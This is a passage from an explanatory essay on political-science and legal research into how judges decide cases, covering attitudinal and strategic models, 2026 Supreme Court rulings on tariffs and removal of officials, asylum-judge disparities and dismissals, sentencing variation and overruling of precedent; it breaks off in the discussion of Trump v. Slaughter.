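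*Attitudes About Attitudes* reports that law professors generally believe the law constrains the Court and that most political scientists do not. According to Braman and Pickerill (2017), in *Path Dependence in Studies of Legal Decision Making*, Tamanaha, who attacked the usual story about formalism, has also accused many political scientists of exaggerating the influence of politics because they misunderstand legal reasoning. The vote counts support a position between the two. Something correlated with the appointing president's party strongly affects votes in the Supreme Court's divided cases and has a smaller effect in the courts of appeals. We can't tell from votes alone how much of this effect comes from judges' policy preferences and how much from their theories of interpretation.

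A lawyer who only wants to forecast a ruling can ignore whether a justice votes by ideology or by legal method, as long as both lead to the same result. The distinction matters to the lawyer when they lead to different results, because a justice who really follows a method can be persuaded by an argument within it, even when she dislikes the outcome.

### Judges in Britain and Canada

Nearly all this evidence is American, and it doesn't transfer easily to other countries. In a 2013 article, the political scientist Chris Hanretty applied a Martin-Quinn-type model to forty years of divided decisions by Britain's law lords, who formed the country's highest court until 2009. The model predicted votes no better than a rule that gave every judge the same chance of siding with the majority. The judges' positions on the model's scale reflected how often they dissented and had nothing to do with left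 and right.

Hanretty's result shows that a top court can have regular disagreements without any visible political pattern. Canada seems to fall between the two countries. In a 2007 book on its Supreme Court, C. L. Ostberg and Matthew Wetstein found that ideology influenced the justices' votes, but in a more complicated way than in the United States.

Differences between the courts may explain part of this. The law lords could not strike down an Act of Parliament, so they had fewer chances to settle political disputes than American justices have. Governments also appointed them without public confirmation hearings, usually from among senior judges. Any of these differences could make politics a poor guide to British rulings, though Hanretty's study doesn't show which matters most.

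## Do judges adjust their votes to what others will accept?

In the attitudinal model, a justice votes for the outcome she likes best, regardless of how others will react. In the strategic model, judges also pursue their preferences but adjust their votes to what colleagues, legislatures, executives or voters will accept. A justice has reason to adjust because she is only one of nine, and Congress can rewrite a statute if it dislikes the Court's reading. If the strategic model is right, a judge's votes do not always reveal what she wants, and neither do the ideal points that researchers estimate from those votes.

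Walter Murphy, a political scientist at Princeton, set out the idea in *Elements of Judicial Strategy* (1964). He read the private papers of earlier justices and asked how a justice could advance a policy with only one vote. Lee Epstein and Jack Knight built a general theory on his work in *The Choices Justices Make* (1998). They assumed that justices mainly pursue policy goals, that each justice's best choice depends on what she expects others to do, and that institutions, meaning formal rules and settled practices, limit her choices.

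### Bargaining inside a court

An opinion normally needs the support of five of the nine justices to become a precedent. The author circulates a draft, and colleagues can join it, ask for changes or threaten to write separately. Epstein and Knight's leading example is *Craig v. Boren* (1976), about an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. Justice William Brennan thought courts should examine laws that treat the sexes differently as strictly as laws that treat races differently. He had argued for this in 1973 but won only three other votes. In *Craig* he proposed a milder test, under which such a law must substantially advance an important government aim, and a majority accepted it. A reader who took the opinion as Brennan's own view would have thought him more moderate than he was.

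The justices also choose their cases, and it takes four votes to accept one. Suppose an appeals court that covers three states makes a conservative ruling, and a liberal justice expects five colleagues to uphold it. She is better off voting against hearing the case, because a loss would extend the ruling to the whole country. Political scientists call this a defensive denial. Gregory Caldeira, John Wright and Christopher Zorn studied votes from the Court's 1982 term and reported in 1999 that justices look ahead in this way.

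Strategy may also explain why a single judge can affect the result on a three-judge appeals panel, although the other two can always outvote her. Frank Cross and Emerson Tiller suggested in 1998 that she can act as a whistleblower, because if her colleagues depart from established doctrine, she can expose them in a dissent and attract a higher court's attention. They tested this on cases about government agencies, where the doctrine at the time required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of a statute. When the doctrine conflicted with the majority's politics, panels with one judge from the other party followed it about three-fifths of the time, compared with only about a third for panels from a single party.

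The lone judge may instead have persuaded her colleagues by argument, which would not be strategic. In some cases she probably gives way to them, because a dissent takes work and may annoy people she will sit with for years.

### A game with Congress and the president

The best-known strategic model concerns statutes. Imagine that every possible reading of a statute has a place on a scale from 0 to 100. The Court prefers 20, Congress prefers 50 and the president prefers 70. Each wants the final law to be as close as possible to its preferred point. The Court chooses a reading first, and Congress and the president can then amend the statute if they both agree. (The model ignores Congress's power to override a veto by two-thirds votes.)

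If the Court picks 20, Congress and the president would both rather have 50, so they will amend the statute. The new law depends on who has more bargaining power. Suppose the president can make Congress a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Congress will accept anything closer to 50 than 20 is, so anything up to 80, and the president gets his favourite, 70. If the Court picks 40, Congress will accept nothing above 60, so the president proposes 60. If the Court picks 50, Congress already has what it wants and refuses any change.

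| Court's reading | Response | Final law | Distance from the Court's 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Amendment | 70 | 50 |
| 40 | Amendment | 60 | 40 |
| 50 | None | 50 | 30 |
| 60 | None | 60 | 40 |

The Court therefore picks 50. In a constitutional case it picks 20, because no statute can override its ruling and amending the Constitution takes two-thirds of both houses and three-quarters of the states.

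A court that preferred 60 could choose 60, since any move from there would make either Congress or the president worse off. The model therefore predicts a compromise only when the Court is more extreme than both of them, and the Court has more freedom the further apart they are.

The result also depends on two assumptions. The first is that the president, not Congress, can dictate the amendment. If Congress could, the final law would be 50 whether the Court had picked 20 or 50, and the Court would have a reason to compromise only if it disliked being overruled. The second is that Congress is certain to act, although it is busy and most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes. Suppose an amendment to 70 passes with probability *p*. If the Court picks 20, the law will end up an average of 50*p* from the Court's preferred point. If it picks 50, the law will be 30 away. The Court should therefore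 pick 20 whenever *p* is below 60%, so a perfectly strategic court may vote just as the attitudinal model predicts.

### Do justices fear Congress?

Segal, who helped develop the attitudinal model, tested the game in 1997 on the justices' postwar votes in cases about statutes. He found very few signs that justices moved towards Congress and the president when the game predicted they would. The justices nearly always seemed to vote for what they preferred.

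Michael Bailey and Forrest Maltzman reached a different conclusion in *The Constrained Court* (2011). They found that justices do respond to changes in what the elected branches want, though not all to the same degree, and that legal principles such as respect for precedent also affect votes. Any test of the game has to place justices, legislators and presidents on one scale, although they vote on different things. Bailey and Maltzman did this using public statements that presidents and members of Congress had made about particular Supreme Court cases.

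The two results conflict partly because the researchers measured positions differently. Bailey and Maltzman's common scale is an improvement, but it relies on politicians' comments about cases, and politicians choose which cases to comment on and may comment for effect. Both studies could also miss some of the constraint, because justices who fear a reaction from Congress can refuse to hear a case, which leaves no votes to count.

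The political scientist Tom Clark collected the bills that members of Congress introduced between 1877 and 2006 to curb the federal courts, for example by removing their power over certain subjects. In a 2009 article, he reported that the Supreme Court struck down fewer federal statutes when Congress was more hostile to it. Hardly any such bills become law, so Clark treats them mainly as a signal that the public is losing patience with the Court. He argues that justices hold back because they need public support to get people to obey their rulings.

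This finding fits poorly with the simple game, which predicts that the Court will do as it likes in constitutional cases because Congress can't reverse those rulings by statute. But Congress can cut the Court's budget or add justices. Clark's evidence is a correlation over time, however, and a hostile Congress may also pass different laws or lead to different lawsuits.

### Sentences before an election

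The clearest evidence that judges respond to outsiders comes from state courts, because most American states require trial judges to face voters. Gregory Huber and Sanford Gordon (2004) examined 22,095 sentences for serious crimes in Pennsylvania, where sitting judges face a yes-or-no vote every ten years. Judges gave longer sentences as the vote approached. Huber and Gordon attributed at least 1,818 to 2,705 years of imprisonment to this effect, or 1 to 1.5 months per case.

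Carlos Berdejó and Noam Yuchtman (2013) found that judges in Washington State gave sentences about 10% longer at the end of their electoral cycle than at the beginning. Much of the increase came from sentences above the range in the state's sentencing guidelines, which makes it less likely that prosecutors, who also run for office, caused the whole pattern by bringing tougher charges.

Neither ideology nor the law explains these results well, because the law doesn't change with the electoral calendar and a judge's ideology is unlikely to. But when Christian Dippel and Michael Poyker added eight more states in 2019, they found that only some had a sentencing cycle, depending on how competitive the elections were. Federal judges never face voters, so these studies can't show how Supreme Court justices behave.

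### The tariff ruling

Two Supreme Court decisions from 2026 show how hard it is to identify strategy in a single case. The first is *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. President Trump had declared emergencies over drug smuggling and trade deficits and imposed tariffs (taxes on imports) of at least 10% on goods from every trading partner. He relied on a 1977 statute that lets the president "regulate" imports during an emergency. The statute does not specifically authorise tariffs (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and on February 20 the Court held by six votes to three that it does not authorise them at all.

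The legal reasons Chief Justice Roberts gave are easy to accept as his real ones. The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. When Congress has shared its tariff power, it has used words like "duty" and usually capped the rate or the duration. The government could not point to any other statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. Justice Kavanaugh's dissent also had good legal support. In 1976 the Court had unanimously allowed import fees under a statute that let the president "adjust" imports. A year earlier, an appeals court had upheld President Nixon's tariffs because an earlier statute contained the same words about regulating imports.

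Justice Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, supplied much of the evidence for an attitudinal reading. Under the major questions doctrine, the government must show clear authority from Congress before it claims an extraordinary power. Gorsuch pointed out that the liberal justices had read broad statutes generously when Democratic administrations relied on them to require vaccinations, stop evictions, restrict power plants and cancel student debt, but now read a broad statute narrowly. Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito had applied the doctrine in the past but declined to apply it to Trump's tariffs.

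Both groups gave legal reasons for the difference. The liberals relied on the statute's context and on the fact that no earlier president had used it for tariffs. The dissenters argued that the doctrine does not apply to foreign affairs. But each group's reasoning favoured the side its politics would suggest. Only Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett applied the doctrine to presidents of both parties.

The most interesting passage for a strategic reading is Roberts's observation that if the statute did allow tariffs, Congress could stop them only with a veto-proof majority. The president needs only ordinary legislation to get the power the Court denied him. Justices who wanted Congress to keep control over tariffs therefore had a reason to rule against him. The same fact supports Roberts's legal argument, because a Congress that knew how hard it would be to take the power back would probably not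 have given it away in vague language.

The Court also avoided some likely conflict by not deciding whether the government had to refund the billions it had collected. Kavanaugh predicted that Trump could impose most of the same tariffs under other statutes. If he was right, the president could obey the ruling while giving up fairly little. But a court that mainly wanted to avoid a fight would hardly have ruled against a president who had claimed that the tariffs would decide whether the country was rich or poor. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs* points out that the ruling removed the legal basis for tariffs on almost every trading partner.

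The votes on Roberts's opinion are clearer evidence of bargaining, or at least of its limits. Only Gorsuch and Barrett joined his section on the major questions doctrine. The three liberals joined the parts that relied on the statute's words, so only those parts have majority support.

### Lisa Cook and the Federal Reserve

The governors who run the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, serve 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause". In August 2025 President Trump tried to fire one of them, Lisa Cook, accusing her of having committed mortgage fraud before she took office, which she denies. A trial court ordered that she stay in her job during her lawsuit. On June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Supreme Court voted five to four against suspending that order.

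Roberts again wrote the majority opinion. He relied on a 1901 decision in which the Court said that an officer with a fixed term must get notice and a hearing before removal. He presumed that Congress knew this rule when it created the Federal Reserve twelve years later. Trump had given Cook no real chance to answer the charges. Thomas replied in dissent that the statute does not mention a hearing and that the 1901 remark was not part of what that case decided.

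The votes in the two cases don't fit a single ranking from left to right.

| Justices | Tariffs | Cook |
|---|---|---|
| Sotomayor, Kagan, Jackson, Roberts | Against Trump | Against Trump |
| Gorsuch, Barrett | Against Trump | For Trump |
| Kavanaugh | For Trump | Against Trump |
| Thomas, Alito | For Trump | For Trump |

If a single left-right cutoff explains the votes in each case, Kavanaugh has to be to the right of Gorsuch and Barrett on tariffs but to their left on Cook. The attitudinal model can account for this if the justices have separate attitudes to trade and central banking. They may, but it would be circular to infer those attitudes from the votes they are supposed to explain. We also can't learn much about Barrett's view of the Federal Reserve from her vote on Cook, because she objected mainly that the Court was deciding questions the lower courts had not considered and that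 the trial court's order was too broad.

Barrett's dissent supports the strategic reading in another way. On the same day, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court held that the president may fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. She asked, "How can history support both a categorical rule and a carveout?" The majority answered that the early national banks had also been independent of the president. A strategic explanation is that Roberts and Kavanaugh wanted to give the president control over most agencies without alarming financial markets. Kavanaugh wrote that he "would not risk destabilizing the U. S. economy" by leaving the Federal Reserve's status open. The majority settled that constitutional question even though the government had not raised it.

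Kavanaugh's remark shows that he considered consequences, but not that he gave up a result he preferred. He may think that an independent central bank is good policy, or that the Constitution permits one. His vote was strategic only if he would have voted differently without the risk of a bad reaction.

The ruling also required little of the president, since the majority said he could try again after giving Cook notice and a chance to respond. By August the White House had told her that Trump was considering firing her (CBS News, *Trump mounts new effort to oust Lisa Cook from Fed board*), and it also demanded a response from her (ABC News, *Trump moving forward with attempt to fire Lisa Cook*, 2026). A cautious court might choose a requirement the president could easily meet, but a right to notice and a hearing never guarantees that an officer will keep her job.

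Congress could still list the permitted causes for removal, repeal the for-cause protection or specify whether a governor gets a hearing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). If the Court had held the protection unconstitutional, Congress could not have restored it by statute.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

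The best evidence is in the justices' private papers, which usually become public only decades later. If Kavanaugh first voted to let Trump remove Cook, a switch prompted by a brief about financial panic would support the strategic reading, while one prompted by a colleague's memo about the 1901 precedent would support the legal reading. Drafts could also show whether the majority in the tariff case left out refunds to keep a vote or because nobody had fully argued the point.

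Without the papers, researchers need cases in which only one factor changes. If a Democratic president claimed a similar emergency power over trade, justices who follow a legal rule should vote as they did in February, while those who vote by party should switch sides. To test for strategy, researchers could compare similar statutory cases before and after an election that makes a congressional override much more likely. Justices who respond to Congress should move towards its position in those cases and move less, or not at all, in constitutional ones.

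Cook's case may provide another test. The majority said a cause for removal must show real unfitness for the job and not just be an excuse to find a "more congenial" replacement. If Trump fires her again after hearing her answer, the justices could no longer satisfy both sides by asking for better procedure, and they may have to apply that standard to the evidence about her mortgages.

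## How much depends on which judge hears the case?

All nine Supreme Court justices hear the same cases, so anyone can compare their votes. But most people who go to court face a single judge and never learn what another would have decided. Researchers can still estimate how often the choice of judge matters, because many courts assign cases at random or by a rule unrelated to the merits.

### What random assignment shows

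Suppose Judge A grants 20% of the applications she hears and Judge B grants 70%. If lawyers could pick their judge, B might be getting stronger cases. Randomly assigning cases to judges or appeals panels evens out the mix of cases over time, so a large and lasting gap must come from the judges. Samaha (2009), in *Randomization in Adjudication*, lists this "natural experiment" on judges' behaviour as a benefit of random assignment.

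Now imagine that both judges decided the same 100 applications separately. The table shows the least and the most they could disagree.

| Outcome | Least disagreement | Most disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both grant | 20 | 0 |
| Only A grants | 0 | 20 |
| Only B grants | 50 | 70 |
| Both refuse | 30 | 10 |
| Total decided differently | 50 | 90 |

So at least half of these cases would come out differently before the other judge, even if B would grant everything that A would. Fischman's *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication* gives the general rule. The minimum share of cases that two judges would decide differently is the difference between their grant rates. The maximum is the sum of their grant rates or the sum of their refusal rates, whichever is smaller.

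Two judges who each grant half of their applications may agree about every case or about none, so comparing approval rates can miss a great deal of disagreement. *Judicial Errors*, a study of Canadian refugee appeals, partly avoids this problem by using the fact that more than one official considers each case in turn. It finds that judges disagree on at least 17% of appeals, although they approve only 14% on average. Earlier methods would have put the minimum at about 7%.

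Small samples can cause the opposite problem by making judges look more different than they are. If two judges would both grant half of their applications in the long run, their grant rates after 50 cases each will differ by ten percentage points or more over a third of the time. A gap between two judges therefore means little until both have decided many cases.

### Asylum decisions

To get asylum in the United States, an immigrant must show a well-founded fear of persecution on certain grounds, such as religion or political opinion. A single immigration judge decides each claim. Immigration judges work for the Justice Department, which can dismiss them, rather than for the judicial branch. Administrators in each immigration court generally assign cases to even out the workload, without considering how strong each case is.

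*Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) analysed 140,000 decisions that 225 immigration judges made in the early 2000s. In Miami, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another in the same building granted it to 88%. The other judge would have decided at least 83% of those applications differently.

The study also found large gaps between cities. Chinese applicants won 7% of their cases in Atlanta and 76% in Orlando. This comparison is weaker evidence about judges, because an applicant's address determines the court and different kinds of applicants may settle in different places. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues doubted that differences among applicants could explain such a large gap.

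Fischman estimated how often a typical pair of judges would disagree, since the two most extreme judges in a court are not typical. He used 2,593 applications by Chinese immigrants in New York in 2003. Among the 27 judges who decided at least 50 of them, grant rates ran from 2% to 89% and were spread fairly evenly in between. If all the judges had the same underlying grant rate, chance alone would have produced a spread of roughly 20 percentage points. Fischman estimated that two judges picked at random would disagree on at least 29% of the applications and at most 52%.

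What this implies about the law depends on one's theory of law. If every application has exactly one correct answer, many of the decisions must have been wrong. With rates spread evenly from 2% to 89%, the average error rate would be about 22% even if the judge in the middle of the range were always right, which is the assumption that makes it lowest. On Holmes's prediction theory, it is hard to see how a judge could be wrong. If no judge was wrong, the law must have left at least 87% of the applications open, because the strictest and the most generous judge would have decided that many differently. A position between these two allows a mixture of error and open questions, but the figures show that they cannot both be rare.

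Some of these disagreements are about facts, as Frank would have expected. In *It's Nearly Impossible to Get Asylum in Chicago Immigration Court*, Fitzpatrick, Cardona-Maguigad and Chen describe a gay Venezuelan man who testified in August 2026 that police officers had kidnapped and sexually assaulted him. The judge doubted parts of his story, including whether two officers could have fitted on one motorcycle with him. The judge also concluded that the officers had acted on a personal grudge, which is not a ground for asylum. Another judge might have believed the man, and might also have classified the officers' motive differently.

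The gaps within courts lasted for decades. In the six years to September 2024, individual immigration judges in San Francisco refused between 1.3% and 91.6% of asylum claims, according to *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* by TRAC, a nonprofit group that collects government records. These rates are not adjusted for differences in the judges' caseloads, such as how many applicants are in detention or have no lawyer, so they may overstate how much the outcome depends on the judge.

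### Dismissals and appointments since 2025

The immigration courts have since changed much faster than any other American court. Judges granted 38.2% of asylum applications in August 2024 and 19.2% a year later, according to TRAC. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) reports that the rate had fallen to 5.5% by June 2026. The decline began under President Biden, from a rate above 50% early in his term.

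The Trump administration also replaced much of the bench. TRAC counts 279 immigration judges who were fired or resigned in fiscal years 2025 and 2026, or 38% of the number employed when that period began. Under Biden, about 5% left each year. *Immigration judges are purged as Trump speeds deportations*, a New York Times investigation from April 2026, reports that under the current administration, the judges who were dismissed had granted asylum to 46% of applicants, those who kept their jobs granted it to 15%, and the administration's own appointees granted it to about 6%. A high grant rate did not explain every dismissal. Five of the first seven judges fired in San Francisco had higher grant rates than their colleagues, but one had the lowest rate in the court, according to ABA Journal's *Trump administration fires immigration judges*.

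A rough calculation suggests that replacing judges caused less than half of the fall. Suppose that every judge had the same caseload, that all 279 who left had granted 46% of applications, and that the new judges who took over their cases granted 6%. The grant rate would have fallen by 40 points in 38% of cases, which lowers the overall rate by about 15 points. The overall rate actually fell by about 33 points between August 2024 and June 2026. The dismissed judges may have granted a larger share before 2025, which would raise the estimate, but judges who left for other reasons probably granted a smaller share, which would lower it.

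Much of the rest came from judges who stayed. TRAC followed 130 judges who decided asylum cases from 2021 to 2026. Three-quarters of them refused a larger share of claims in 2026 than in 2021, and the increase averaged 33 percentage points. The New York Times found that the broad decline in approvals remained after adjusting for applicants' nationality, date of entry and detention, so a change in who applied is unlikely to be the main reason.

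Government pressure is probably one reason. More than two dozen judges told the newspaper that they felt they had to deport people or risk losing their jobs. A senior official warned in a June 2025 memo that judges who favoured one side could face discipline. A Justice Department spokesperson replied that the memo "does not tell judges to rule in favor of either party". These judges' behaviour fits the strategic model better than the attitudinal one, although changes in official asylum policy may also have affected their decisions.

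EOIR (2026), the Justice Department office that runs the immigration courts, announced in October that it had hired more than 300 permanent judges in a year and that they were committed to hearing cases "uniformly". The courts have probably become more uniform. If judges grant 5.5% of applications on average, two judges picked at random can disagree on at most about 11% of cases. In New York in 2003, two judges picked at random disagreed on at least 29%.

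Consistent decisions can still be wrong. Fischman imagines a court with two judges who decide every case wrongly and in the same way. Adding a third judge who is always right would make that court less consistent but more accurate. For an asylum applicant in 2026, the outcome depends less than it used to on which judge hears the case and more on who runs the Justice Department.

### Federal sentences before and after 2005

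Federal trial judges serve for life, so the government cannot put the same pressure on them. Until the late 1980s they could choose almost any sentence up to the legal maximum. In a 1974 study, Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge asked federal judges in and around New York to sentence the same defendants on paper. One defendant got three years from one judge and twenty from another.

Congress responded by creating a commission to write sentencing guidelines, which set a range of months for each combination of crime and criminal record. Judges had to stay within the range in most cases. *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (Yang, 2013) reviews the results. In 25 cities that assigned cases randomly enough to study, the expected difference between two judges' sentences fell from 17% (4.9 months) just before the guidelines to 11% (3.9 months)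 in their first years.

In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court extended *Apprendi*'s rule about juries and made the guidelines advisory. In two 2007 decisions, the Court gave trial judges still more freedom. It told appeals courts to defer to trial judges' sentences, and it let trial judges reject a guideline because they disagreed with its policy.

Yang matched more than 600,000 defendants sentenced from 2000 to 2009 to their judges. She compared the average judge in a courthouse with one who was a standard deviation harsher, which typically means harsher than about five-sixths of her colleagues. Before *Booker*, the harsher judge added 2.6 months to a sentence. After the 2007 decisions she added 5.3. (The version Yang published in 2014 uses a smaller set of almost 400,000 defendants.)

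The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Intra-City Differences in Federal Sentencing Practices* (2019) compared judges' sentences with the average in their city, across 30 cities, and found that differences grew more slowly after 2011. VICE News' *Federal judges are giving out shorter sentences in 30 cities* reported that the differences had still widened in 25 of the 30.

These results count against the strongest versions of legal realism. If rules did not constrain judges, making the guidelines advisory should have changed little, yet the gap between judges roughly doubled. But the gap existed even while the guidelines were binding, and Yang also traces part of the disparity to prosecutors, who decide whether to bring charges that carry a mandatory minimum sentence.

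### Lunch, heat, football and streaks

According to a popular caricature of legal realism, justice depends on what the judge ate for breakfast. Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso tested something close to this in *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (2011), using 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges who headed parole boards. Most of the rulings were on prisoners' requests for release. Two food breaks divided each day into three sessions. Judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and nearly none by the end, and the rate returned to about 65% after the break. The researchers suggested that making repeated decisions tires judges, who then choose the easier option of leaving the prisoner where he is.

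They did not control the order of the cases. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied the same year that the boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and that prisoners without lawyers usually came last in each group. Those prisoners succeeded much less often than those with lawyers. Danziger and colleagues answered that the drop remained after they accounted for legal representation. That addresses one reason weak cases might come late, but there may be others.

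Andreas Glöckner raised a different problem in 2016. Favourable rulings took about seven minutes on average and unfavourable ones about five. A judge who wants to eat on time will leave a case until after the break if the file shows that it will take a while. The last cases of a session will then be mostly quick refusals, even if hunger and fatigue change no decisions. Glöckner's simulations showed that such scheduling could produce a sizeable part of the drop, and he concluded that the original study had overestimated the effect.

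So the pattern in the Israeli rulings is real, but it is poor evidence that hunger makes judges harsher. A 2023 study of criminal cases in Pakistan and India found that Muslim judges acquitted more defendants when the daily Ramadan fast was longer. But fasting is a religious practice as well as a cause of hunger, so the study doesn't settle the matter either.

The evidence on outdoor temperature is weaker. In a 2019 study of 207,000 American immigration cases, Anthony Heyes and Soodeh Saberian reported that a 10°F increase in temperature reduced decisions in the applicant's favour by about 6.5%. Holger Spamann found errors in their code and data. Correcting them shrank the estimate by two-thirds and left it statistically indistinguishable from zero. When he extended the data to cover 1990 to 2019, the estimate changed sign.

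Ozkan Eren and Naci Mocan (2018) studied juvenile courts in Louisiana and found that judges gave longer sentences in the week after Louisiana State University's football team unexpectedly lost. The effect was concentrated among judges who had studied at the university, as one would expect if disappointment caused it. But a strong team seldom loses games it is expected to win, so the result depends on few weeks. No reanalysis of it has been as thorough as Spamann's.

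The best-supported of these findings is small. Daniel Chen, Tobias Moskowitz and Kelly Shue (2016) found that asylum judges who had just granted an application were up to 3.3 percentage points less likely to grant the next one. They attributed this to the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that a run of one result makes the other more likely. A judge may also find an ordinary case weak because she has just heard a strong one. Chen and colleagues found similar patterns among loan officers in India and baseball umpires, so the result is unlikely to be a quirk of the asylum data. They estimated that the sequence of earlier decisions changes about 2% of asylum rulings.

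### Lasting differences and momentary noise

The economist Norris separates a judge's leniency from her consistency. In his model, a judge grants a claim if it looks strong enough to her, but she misjudges the strength of some claims. She is more lenient if she accepts weaker claims, and more consistent if she assesses their strength more accurately. Two judges with the same standard will still disagree if they make random mistakes about different claims.

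Suppose a judge grants 40% of applications but would decide one in ten differently on another day. If the government replaces her with someone who has the same standard and makes as many random mistakes, some applicants who would have lost will win, and about as many who would have won will lose. Nobody could have predicted which, so neither the applicants nor the government has a reason to prefer either judge. If her replacement grants 6%, most of the applicants she would have approved will lose. The appointment also matters if the new judge grants 40% but reliably disbelieves a kind of claim that the old judge accepted.

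Researchers can tell lasting differences between judges from momentary ones by splitting each judge's cases at random into two halves. A judge who is lenient by conviction will be generous in both halves, while the effects of bad mornings and lost football games will mostly cancel out. Those effects also largely cancel out in the New York asylum figures, because each judge's rate is an average over at least 50 cases. The strictest and most generous judges there differ by 87 points, far more than the 3.3 points that Chen and colleagues found for the order of cases. In asylum cases, at least, a judge's settled outlook matters much more than her mood. An AI model whose answers vary less than a judge's could remove some of the momentary variation, but someone would still have to decide how lenient it should be.

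Appointments can affect the amount of noise as well. *Judicial Errors* finds that the quality of Canadian judges' decisions improves with experience and declines with workload. A government that replaces experienced judges with new ones and gives them more cases should therefore expect more random mistakes, whatever standard the new judges apply.

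## Does the law change when the judges change?

New immigration judges can refuse claims that their predecessors would have granted, but they can't rewrite the legal test for asylum. New Supreme Court justices can change the test, because the Court has the power to overrule its precedents. The Court can reverse the rule that courts enforce under the Constitution even if the text has stayed the same for a century.

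### The tests for overruling

Stare decisis binds lower courts strictly, so a trial judge must apply a Supreme Court precedent even if she expects the justices to abandon it. The justices treat their own precedents as only presumptively binding. The National Constitution Center's *A short list of overturned Supreme Court landmark decisions* quotes Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in 1932 that courts should usually follow precedent because it is more important that a rule be "settled than that it be settled right". He added that the Court had often overruled its constitutional decisions, because Congress can't correct those the way it can correct a misreading of a statute.

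The justices usually weigh some or all of these factors:

- how well the earlier Court reasoned
- whether judges can apply the rule consistently
- whether the rule still fits the Court's other decisions
- whether the relevant facts, or people's understanding of them, have changed
- how far people have relied on the rule. The Congressional Research Service report *The Supreme Court's Overruling of Constitutional Precedent* treats economic, societal and government reliance separately.

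The Court has also said that it needs a "special justification" to overrule a precedent, beyond thinking the precedent wrong. No formula determines how much each factor counts. But stare decisis makes a difference only if justices sometimes keep a precedent they believe is mistaken, and researchers can look for cases where they do.

### Paper money, murder victims and abortion

During the Civil War, Congress made paper notes legal tender, so creditors who had lent gold dollars had to accept notes worth less. On February 7, 1870, in *Hepburn v. Griswold*, the Supreme Court held by four votes to three that Congress could not impose this on debts made before the law. Chief Justice Salmon Chase, who wrote the majority opinion, had helped introduce the notes when he was Treasury secretary.

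The same day, President Ulysses Grant nominated William Strong and Joseph Bradley to two empty seats. Strong had already upheld the law as a state judge in Pennsylvania. Fifteen months later, in the *Legal Tender Cases*, the two new justices joined the three dissenters and overruled *Hepburn* by five votes to four. Each of the seven justices who sat in both cases voted the same way both times.

*Payne v. Tennessee* (1991) followed a similar pattern. In 1987 the Court had held, five to four, that a jury deciding on a death sentence may not hear how the murder affected the victim's family. It extended the rule in 1989, again by one vote. Lewis Powell, who wrote the first opinion, retired in 1987, and William Brennan, who wrote the second, retired in 1990. In *Payne* the Court overruled both decisions, six to three. Chief Justice Rehnquist noted that both had been decided by the narrowest of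 margins over spirited dissents. Thurgood Marshall replied that "Power, not reason, is the new currency of this Court's decisionmaking", and that neither the law nor the facts had changed in four years, only the Court's personnel.

New appointments do not always change the law. *Roe v. Wade* (1973) held that the Constitution protects a right to abortion. By 1992, Republican presidents had appointed eight of the nine justices, and many people expected the Court to overrule *Roe*. But in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* that year, three of those appointees, Sandra Day O'Connor, Anthony Kennedy and David Souter, supplied the votes to keep what they called *Roe*'s essential holding, partly because of stare decisis.

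In his first term, Trump appointed three justices, including the successors to Kennedy and to Ruth Bader Ginsburg, another supporter of *Roe*. In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), five justices overruled *Roe* and *Casey*. Samuel Alito wrote for the majority that the Constitution does not mention abortion and that the right had no deep roots in American history. He also called *Roe* badly reasoned, *Casey*'s test unworkable and the claimed reliance on the two decisions too intangible for a court to measure. Roberts would have upheld Mississippi's ban on abortion after 15 weeks without going further. The three liberal justices wrote that the Court had reversed course only "because the composition of this Court has changed".

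### The firing of Rebecca Slaughter

Congress created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1914 to prevent unfair methods of competition. The commission has five members with seven-year terms, no more than three from one party, and the president may remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Franklin Roosevelt fired William Humphrey, a conservative member, in a one-line letter that gave no such cause. After Humphrey died, his executor sued for his pay.

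In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Court ruled unanimously against Roosevelt. Nine years earlier, in *Myers v. United States*, it had held that the president could fire a postmaster without the Senate's consent. The justices said the cases differed because a postmaster was a purely executive officer, whereas the FTC did "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" work and exercised no part of the executive power.

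In March 2025 Trump fired the commission's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He alleged no neglect or misconduct and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued under the statute that had protected Humphrey. A trial court ruled for her in July. In September an appeals court refused to suspend that ruling, because the Supreme Court had already answered the question and the government had "no prospect of success on appeal".

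This was wrong as a forecast. The justices had been weakening *Humphrey's Executor* for years, and legal experts had long expected them to rule against it, according to ABA Journal. But the appeals judges' job was to apply the precedent until the Supreme Court overruled it.

On September 22 the Supreme Court suspended the trial court's order, and that suspension kept Slaughter out of office. In the same interim order, *Trump v. Slaughter* (2025), the Court told both sides to argue whether it should overrule *Humphrey's Executor*. The majority gave no explanation, according to 6abc's *Supreme Court allows Trump firing of FTC commissioner*. Kagan objected in dissent that the Court could reach this result only by reversing the rule in *Humphrey's Executor*.

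The U.S. Supreme Court issued the final decision, *Trump v. Slaughter*, on June 29, 2026. Roberts wrote for six justices. He began with the Constitution's text, which vests "the executive Power" in one president and requires him to take care that the laws are faithfully executed. No president can do this alone, and Roberts reasoned that subordinates answer to the president, and through him to voters, only if he can fire them at will.

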